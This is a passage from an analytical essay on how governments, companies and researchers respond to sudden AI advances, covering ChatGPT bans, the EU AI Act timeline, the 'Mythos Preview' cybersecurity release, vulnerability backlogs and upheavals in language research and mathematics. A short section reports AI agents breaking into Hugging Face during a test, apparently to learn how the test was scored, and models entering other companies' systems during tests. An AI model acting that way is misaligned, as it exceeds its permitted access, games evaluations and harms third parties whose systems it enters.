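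Rohin Shah, the editor of a newsletter on alignment research, pointed to other differences between the pandemic and AI. He thought most institutions had taken about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if its dangers took years to develop. He also expected the causes of misbehavior in AI to stay much the same as systems got stronger, so researchers could study them early. And the aim with AI is to prevent a dangerous system from being deployed, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease.

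His point about time is the strongest of these. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows more than 30,000-fold in two months if nothing slows it. An AI measure that doubles every four months grows by about 40% in that time. The same delay does far less harm with AI, although passing a law usually takes much longer than ordering a lockdown. Shah's claim that the pandemic had posed many new problems was weaker, and he partly withdrew it after another reader objected that governments had failed at familiar tasks too.

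It is also unclear whether institutions learned during the pandemic. Krakovna later noted that Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers didn't want to cancel Christmas, and that several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that practice helps them respond to familiar warnings. The gains may not last. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (2022) draws on a theory that organizations tighten their precautions after a disaster and relax them as years pass without another.

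Vaccine development was a great success during the pandemic. Drug regulators authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers had already spent years on the underlying methods and on related viruses, so here, too, a fast response relied on work done before the shock.

### Whether a warning shot would help

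People who hope that governments will act in time often count on a *warning shot*, an AI accident that frightens everyone but is still recoverable. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this hope in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), pointing to governments' failure to learn from Covid-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, cost trillions of dollars and may have started in a laboratory, yet governments kept funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Soares argues that AI will be much harder to restrain, because an enormous industry wants to build it, while only a handful of researchers wanted gain-of-function work.

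Soares considers two replies. One is that AI may need only modest help from governments. The other is that people who worry about such risks were too junior in 2020 and will have more influence next time. He has some sympathy for the second, but doubts that good advisers make much difference.

Readers answered with cases of governments acting strongly, sometimes before any disaster. Governments and companies fixed their computers before 2000, the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, and astronomers now track dangerous asteroids. These successes had advantages that efforts to manage AI may lack, such as a known deadline or a clear solution. A defender of Soares replied that controlling advanced AI would be harder than anything governments have ever achieved, so matching their past best would not be enough.

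Soares's test also ended early, less than three years after the pandemic began. One reader with campaigning experience noted that activists expect a major reform to take six to ten years. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. Soares's 2022 description of the results as "approximately nothing" is therefore no longer accurate, though the order falls far short of the worldwide ban he had in mind.

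Another argument for pessimism comes from game theory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. A simplified version shows why a fright might not slow them down. Suppose that coming first is worth V to company A, coming second is worth nothing, and a disaster costs each side D. The chance of disaster is a if A deploys first and b if its rival does. A's gain from being first is then:

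(V − aD) − (0 − bD) = V + (b − a)D

If both companies are equally careful, the chance of disaster is the same whichever is first (a = b). The harm from a disaster, D, then doesn't affect the gain from being first, so a warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of D doesn't change either company's incentive to hurry. But if A thinks it is the more careful one, the warning gives it more reason to hurry. With V = 10, a = 5% and b = 10%, A's gain from being first rises from 15 to 20 when D rises from 100 to 200. Both companies may think they are the more careful one, in which case the warning gives both more reason to hurry.

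The harm from a disaster, D, cancels out only when a company chooses between first and second place. If neither company deploys, there is no disaster, so a higher D makes an enforceable agreement to stop more attractive to both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making companies liable for harm or making the winner share its profits. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits the model quite well. Both sides had seen what the bomb did, but they kept building because neither trusted the other to stop.

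All these examples are famous, which makes it hard to estimate from them how often shocks lead to action. People remember Sputnik because so much followed it, and Covid-19 as a failure because so many people died. Shocks that governments handled quietly, or ignored without consequences, rarely become case studies. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues avoided this problem in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021) by comparing 85 countries, whether or not their disasters were well known. They measured how much each country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and whether its disasters in the first period had been worse or more frequent than usual.

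Most of the countries improved, but those with worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for income, type of disaster and how good a country's policies had been at the start. Chile and Japan both had disasters with death tolls that were unusually high by their own standards, but Chile then reported large improvements and Japan reported almost none. The countries graded themselves on a five-point scale, and eight years may be too short to capture slow reforms. Floods and storms are also familiar, whereas an AI disaster might be the first of its kind. Still, the study is better evidence about the typical shock than stories about Sputnik.

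After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided within months to close all its nuclear power stations, while Britain kept its plans to build new ones. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (2024) concludes from such contrasts that an event's features alone can't determine whether policy changes. In Germany, a large movement had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase it out.

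Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar point in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She writes that ChatGPT was a warning shot for her because she had already worked out what a talking computer would imply about later abilities and the time left to regulate them, but most people had no such expectations. In her view, several warning shots in AI have already failed because even the experts couldn't agree at the time on what was happening.

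## How institutions responded to sudden AI advances

ChatGPT surprised many people, though it involved no jump in capability. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. The model behind it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which dated from March of that year. But most of the new users had never talked to a language model before, and neither had most of the officials who now had to decide how to respond.

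### ChatGPT: quick bans and a slow law

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in early January 2023, five weeks after the chatbot's release. It feared that ChatGPT would harm learning and give students wrong answers. Students could still use it at home or on their phones. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban and wrote on the news site Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers.

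On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in the country. The order came four months after ChatGPT's release, but only 11 days after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting data on such a scale and didn't check users' ages. It could already intervene under the EU's data protection regulation, which had applied since 2018. In April it gave OpenAI a list of conditions, and the service returned on April 28 with a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

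The European Union's own response took far longer. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021 that sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. A model that could do thousands of things didn't fit this scheme. National governments added a short provision on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but left most of the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put direct duties on the developers of such models, and the final law kept most of them. All developers of general-purpose models must document them. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk", so its developer must test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

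The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release to political agreement (December 2023) | 12 |
| Agreement to entry into force (August 2024) | 8 |
| Entry into force to the date the duties applied (August 2025) | 12 |
| Duties applied to enforcement (August 2026) | 12 |

Surprise can explain at most the first 12 of those months. During that time, negotiators were also arguing about police use of facial recognition, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on the largest models, partly to protect their own AI companies. The last 24 months were deliberately included to give companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire staff and agree on a code of practice. By the time the Commission could fine anyone, the most advanced publicly available model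 had changed from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.

Better foresight could have saved some of the first year. OpenAI had published GPT-3 ten months before the Commission's proposal, and in 2021 a few outside groups asked for rules on general-purpose systems. But those rules were one part of a large bill, which would have moved at the same pace without them.

### The first weeks after Mythos Preview

By 2026, security officials had plenty of general warning about AI and hacking. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI's most significant effect on hacking up to 2027 was "highly likely" to come from finding software flaws and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Mythos Preview was especially good at writing exploits, and it was about seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity tests.

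Advance warning of the model itself was spread much less evenly. A draft blog post about it leaked because someone at Anthropic had misconfigured the company's publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks when the company announced it on April 7. Most banks, hospitals and small software projects learned about it that day.

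Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to give defenders the model first, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Besides providing free use of the model, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

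On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch, and most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings. The quick response was therefore partly due to luck. Canada's finance ministry, central bank and commercial banks discussed the model that Friday.

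Britain's financial authorities took a little longer to respond. In April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). On May 15, 38 days after the announcement, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank and the Treasury jointly stated that the best models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost.

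That statement told firms how the regulator expected them to apply existing rules and created no new duties, as Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) explains. The NCSC meanwhile told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates, as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports. OECD's *Five Eyes Agencies Warn of Imminent AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) records a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that advanced AI could soon enable catastrophic attacks.

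Officials did all this quickly because none of it required a vote or a budget, but repairing the software took longer. A few more weeks' notice might have made the meetings calmer but would hardly have changed what governments did next.

### More flaws found, few repaired

The number of serious software flaws on public record rose steeply after the announcement. Epoch AI counted those from 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later reported about 1,550 flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with about 490 in the highest month before Mythos.

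Some of this increase probably came from people searching harder. Suppose a model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 that defenders spend running it. Raising their monthly spending from $1 million to $3.62 million would increase the number of flaws found from 100 to 362, or by 262%, with the same model. Actual spending did rise, because of Anthropic's free credits and a similar OpenAI program called Daybreak. The publicity also drew more people to search for flaws.

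Researchers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code to separate ability from effort. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison of this kind. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that older models could have found more flaws if anyone had paid for the search, although recognizing a flaw is easier when someone has already chosen the code to look at.

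Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in this work was that it raised fewer false alarms. It could often show that a suspected flaw was real by writing a working exploit for it. Human experts then spent less time on each report, so the same number of experts could review more reports.

Maintainers still couldn't keep up. In May, eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reported 1,726 confirmed flaws in open-source software, of which they had fixed 97. The table gives later figures from Anthropic (2026), which cover all its Claude models.

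| Open-source findings as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two counts, or a little over three a day. At that pace, they would need almost four more years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports. This estimate is rough because some reports may be false alarms, some fixes may have gone unrecorded, and many of the reports were recent. But a published fix protects only the people who install it.

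The outside firms had also confirmed more than 4,000 flaws that remained unreported because Anthropic and its partners did not have enough people to write them up and send them. Anthropic had expected this kind of trouble, and its April plan listed faster checking and automatic patching among the subjects for future recommendations. By June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) called checking, reporting and fixing flaws the bottleneck. Anthropic said it would shift its support toward that work, and it added about 150 organizations to the project.

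### Whether attacks increased

Evidence on cyberattacks seems to conflict. Polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). But on November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

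Both can be true, because the polls ended at about the time the rise the NCSC reported began. An earlier article supports this order of events. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The two sources also cover different victims. The NCSC hears from organizations, and the people polled may never learn of an attack on a company that holds their data. Polls can also miss moderate changes. In two hypothetical polls of 1,000 people each, a rise in the share reporting an incident from 10% in June to 12% in September could be due to chance.

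*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a list of published reports, has 27 attacks with known or suspected AI use in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. The total had tripled the year before, so the list shows fast growth but no acceleration. AI's role in the attacks changed more, with AI carrying out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. Investigators may also have looked harder for signs of AI after the publicity about Mythos.

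The dates are reasonably consistent with Project Glasswing having held attackers back for six months, until other models caught up, but they don't prove it. Mantell and Stewart report that Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and that by October GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had reached 160. The NCSC named cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models among the reasons for the rise in attacks.

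According to the NCSC, the attackers used AI agents to search faster, longer and more cheaply for things like forgotten passwords and badly protected connections. They exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, so they weren't doing what had made Mythos Preview alarming. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to weaknesses they had lived with for years, so surprise had little to do with their exposure. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless said AI's hacking ability had made "a major step change", so the agency doesn't regard the autumn's simple attacks as the limit.

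### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic wrote on June 2 that safely releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with additional safeguards. Its sister model, Mythos 5, went to selected defenders, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). The general release came nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, while most of the confirmed flaws in open-source software remained unfixed.

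Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans and the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws.

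Fable 5 returned on July 1 with new filters, and a US government testing center had checked its safeguards. In a later issue, Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon, which had raised concerns about the model's behavior, found the same behavior in every leading model it tested, including its own. If so, the government had suspended one company's product over a problem that other companies' models shared. While Fable 5 was unavailable, a Chinese security company presented tools that it claimed were just as good.

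Still, the order withdrew a model in three days, while another government needed 44 months to regulate general-purpose models by statute. Washington could act quickly because export controls already gave the Commerce Department the authority. But officials had no more targeted measure ready, such as an agreed test that a model must pass before release or a list of users who could keep their access, so they used a very broad one.

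Of the three emergency bans, New York's lasted about four and a half months, Italy's four weeks and the American suspension 19 days. The Italian and American bans led the companies to add protections, but New York's seems to have achieved little, because the city had no power over OpenAI and asked it for nothing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed the break-in later that month. The attack can't have completely surprised specialists because, as Epoch AI points out, expert assessments and test scores had already suggested that the best models could carry out this kind of attack.

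METR published the first detailed outside account in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Technical findings therefore became public within weeks, long before any court or regulator reached a view.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, new powers came into force that let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026). The Commission included Anthropic because the company had disclosed that its models had got into other companies'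 systems during tests. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to a Reuters summary.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the break-in. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies here. ChatGPT had led legislators to think about products that millions of people would use, but the next shock came from a company's internal tests, where an unreleased model was working alongside a released one.

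California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state's case thus depends on showing that the attack should not have surprised the company. A judgment could take years, as most large lawsuits do.

### Measures agreed before the surprise

AI companies and governments had prepared for sudden advances in several ways, and events in 2026 tested some of them. One is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a particular precaution if a model reaches a particular level of ability. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which the company would test its models whenever effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model crossed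 a threshold, it would need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if they weren't ready.

The milder part of this policy worked in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It had already prepared stricter security and filters for that situation, so it switched them on when it released the model. The company did not have to be certain that the model had reached the threshold.

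In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the stricter part, its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The race model described earlier follows the same reasoning, which may well be right about a single company's influence. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the commitment, so an outsider could fairly conclude that such a promise holds only until it becomes hard to keep.

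Mythos Preview arrived six weeks later, and no if-then rule seems to have triggered its restricted release. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had set formal thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but listed hacking only as something to keep studying. Project Glasswing was therefore largely improvised, and it was a stronger restriction than the written rules had produced before. The approach had a precedent, though, because OpenAI had released its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months in 2019. Much of the American response to Sputnik also drew on ideas that already existed.

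Staged release had mixed results as a way of gaining time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview and scored 162 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, only three points lower. Anthropic had given defenders a head start of about two weeks over its closest competitor's model, and more than six months over models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The longer head start probably matters more, since criminals prefer a tool that nobody can switch off. In October, Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This turned an emergency measure into a standing system that can be used for the next model from its first day.

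Regular testing helped governments judge Anthropic's Mythos Preview without having to rely on the company's own description of it. Britain's AI Security Institute had been running models through the same simulated computer networks for some time, so officials could compare models on the same test. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview took over one of these networks, called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every time.

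The longer the interval between tests, the more an ability can grow before anyone measures it. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% between quarterly tests and nearly triples between tests six months apart, and a sudden jump can be larger still. Testing at each fourfold increase in computing power guards against this when scale causes the jump, but an improvement in the tools around a model might go unnoticed until the next scheduled test. Results also depend on which version the testers get, and some early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used a weaker version.

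The most useful preparations may be those that don't depend on predicting AI. Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep their most important services running through severe disruption, whatever the cause. The regulators wrote these rules with ordinary failures and attacks in mind. In May 2026 they only had to remind banks of the rules, which helps explain why their statement came so quickly and added nothing new. Nobody yet knows whether the banks would cope with a wave of attacks by an AI model like Mythos.

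A plan can also fail because it has to handle too much work. Software researchers who find a flaw have long told the maintainer privately, then published the details after a fixed period. This routine suited a time when skilled people found flaws one at a time. Anthropic followed it and sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. The routine still worked, but a backlog of reports built up.

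On this evidence, preparation worked best when it gave an institution something it could use immediately, such as a set of tests, a legal power or a finished safeguard. Promises of future restraint worked less well. Improvised responses were fast in every case, but officials who improvised tended to restrict too much or the wrong thing.

### Delays from surprise and from other causes

| Response | Time taken | What made it possible | Main cause of delay |
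|---|---|---|---|
| New York schools block ChatGPT | 5 weeks | Control of school networks | Surprise |
| Italy stops ChatGPT | 4 months | Existing data protection law | No complaint serious enough until the leak |
| EU can enforce duties on general-purpose models | 44 months | A new law | Negotiation and planned waiting periods |
| British financial authorities respond to Mythos | 5 weeks | Existing banking rules | Surprise and coordination |
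| US suspends Fable 5 | 3 days | Existing export controls | Hardly any |
| Maintainers fix most reported flaws | Unfinished after 7 months | People able to check and repair code | Too few of them |
| European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | About 3 months or less | The new AI Act | Ordinary procedure |
| California sues OpenAI | 4 months | The courts | Ordinary legal work |

The causes in the last column are judgments, and most delays have more than one cause. But the delays in which surprise played a large part all lasted about five weeks. The longer delays came from bargaining, legal procedure and a shortage of skilled people, and most of them would have happened even if everyone had seen the advance coming.

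The NCSC published its forecast 11 months before Mythos Preview. If governments and companies had begun hiring and training people to fix open-source software that day, they would have been up to 11 months further along when the reports arrived. That would have been a real gain, but most of the problem would have remained, because the queue would take almost four years to clear at the current pace.

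The public forecast was right about which ability would matter, but few organizations acted on it before April. The announcement of a specific model then brought bankers to the Treasury within hours. Jones and Baumgartner's theory of neglect followed by bursts of attention fits this well. In cybersecurity, the jump left institutions with somewhat less time to prepare, but it also prompted them to start work that they had not started in response to the forecast.

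## How researchers respond when a new system overtakes their methods

Officials who reacted to Mythos Preview relied on researchers to tell them what the model could do and how to contain it. If a jump makes researchers' methods obsolete, that advice may stop when officials need it most. Since 2020, AI has overtaken methods or problems that researchers in language, mathematics and AI safety depended on.

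### Language research after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to make computers handle human language, helped to invent large language models. Quanta Magazine (2025) asked 19 current and former NLP researchers how those models had changed their work. Their accounts are vivid, but they are memories of events from up to eight years earlier, and a sample of 19 people chosen by journalists is too small and selective to show how common any experience was.

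The first upheaval came in October 2018, when Google released BERT, a model that broke records on many language tests. Julian Michael, then a PhD student, remembers researchers abandoning many projects. GPT-3 followed in June 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access and tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years.

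Researchers could download BERT and examine how it worked, but OpenAI kept GPT-3's code private and charged for access. For a while, many in the field disapproved of papers that mainly studied GPT-3. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist, gave up on building another test because she felt she would be doing free product testing for a company.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022), a survey from the summer of 2022, gives firmer evidence of what the field expected. Only 17% of respondents thought larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, though they had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would think so. Respondents could reject such a strong statement and still expect progress, but most of the field clearly wasn't planning around scale.

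ChatGPT came out a few months later. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, says that problems that a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the last. Hugging Face dismissed part of its research team and told Nazneen Rajani, who stayed, to choose between building language models and training them to follow instructions. Some PhD students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, one of those students, knew nobody who quit, though some grew cynical and slowed down. Callison-Burch was better prepared because he had been through the same crisis with GPT-3 two years earlier.

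*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 16,979 preprints and found that half of the first authors in 2023 came from other areas of computer science. Output boomed partly because these newcomers arrived, so the boom is weak evidence of how established researchers fared. Publication records also can't show how many projects researchers abandoned, since abandoned projects rarely become papers. Industry's share of the papers fell, largely because Google and other big companies published less, so outsiders were losing information about the leading models just as more of them wanted to study those models.

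Researchers could also lose access suddenly. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers relied on. After complaints, it let researchers keep using the model.

Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues argue in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that the field had survived something similar. From 2005, companies with enormous collections of text built translation systems that universities couldn't match, but the gap in scale proved temporary. In early 2024, about 14 months after ChatGPT came out, the Allen Institute released OLMo, a language model that academics could examine fully because its code and training data were public. OLMo fell well short of the best commercial models.

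By December 2023, the same annual conference was full of work on prompting and testing language models. Dugan felt there were more people than good ideas. This is nearly the opposite of threat rigidity, because researchers dropped familiar methods quickly and perhaps too completely. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, complains that many of them now study models whose training data they can't see. The outcome was mixed for AI management, because far more people were testing the systems that mattered, but they had less information than BERT's users had had.

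### Mathematics in 2026

As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* said that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. On September 8, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, had found a "singularity" in the equations.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it grew out of a week of discussions, and that the signatories felt they had no time to consult more widely. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a means to understanding. They wrote that when a company rushes to announce a solution, there is no time to isolate the new ideas or credit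 earlier work.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind says mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. For example, no single person can fully absorb the older, human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, because it is spread over thousands of pages. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford makes a different criticism. He shares his colleagues' fear for their jobs but thinks many statements confuse that fear with the purpose of research.

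Surprise doesn't explain all of this anger, because the dispute existed before the September Navier–Stokes result made it urgent. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that mathematicians had begun organizing a new Association for Human Mathematics before the announcement. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had called for action on AI.

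Refereeing was already under strain. In June, Scientific American reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Kretschmer (2026) points out in *On AI Disclosures* that AI makes papers easier to write but not easier to check. He wants journals to require detailed disclosure of AI use, which would help referees know where to look but wouldn't give them more time.

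Researchers also disagreed about credit. An OpenAI paper on the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about points in the plane, listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers objected to singling out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof, since many others had built the model. Most publishers don't accept AI tools as authors, because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. That rule doesn't settle how to divide credit among hundreds of employees, or between them and the mathematicians whose ideas the model learned.

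Disclosure of AI use changed much faster. Abrishami found that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, then read all 152 new preprints in two fields from the week after the Navier–Stokes news.

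| Statement about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| Used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| Used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie (2026) says in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* that 35% is probably too low. If authors who gave no statement used AI for mathematics as often as those who gave one, the real share would be 79%. But authors who used AI had more reason to write a statement, so that figure may be too high. De Bie also emailed every paper's authors to ask for a clear statement. He got 33 replies, and several authors promised to add one. Springer, a large publisher, told his journal's editors that it would make statements compulsory by the end of the year.

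The evidence on training is mostly anecdotal, but one case is well documented. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and about 2,000 people applied to compete or judge. The critics feared that it would produce many poor papers and that companies would take credit for students' work. By late September, the two sides had agreed that teams would instead look for new proofs of known results, and that some would spend two months afterward writing them up with mentors. The students would still use AI but would have to understand what it produced.

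Other responses began within weeks. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, lists guidance for PhD students, a public project to fix unclear proofs and missing citations in papers that OpenAI released on October 6, and a $15 million program from the Simons Foundation. The program will develop standards for judging AI tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to fund it even though their own tools will be judged. Torres sees no consensus yet on credit or disclosure.

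Another shock came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25 (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

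Referees would have needed months or years to check a conventional proof of this importance, so automatic checking removes much of one bottleneck. Understanding the proof takes longer. At 200 lines an hour, a generous pace chosen for illustration, reading all 17 million lines would take 85,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. Even the shorter version would take 380 hours, or more than two months.

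### Who does safety research, and on which systems

Language researchers and mathematicians could take a year to adjust to a new system without endangering anyone, but safety researchers may not be able to. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022) that the speed of change also determines what safety researchers' job is.

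He wrote that if powerful AI arrives suddenly, the danger will not look much more obvious beforehand than it does now. The people who already worry about it will then have to do most of the research, and they should focus on solving the technical problems. If AI advances gradually, many of the same problems will appear first in weaker commercial systems. Companies will assign far more people to them, because a product that deceives its users is bad for business. In that case, the researchers who worried early should look for problems that companies will miss or handle carelessly, so they have to predict who will notice which problems, and when.

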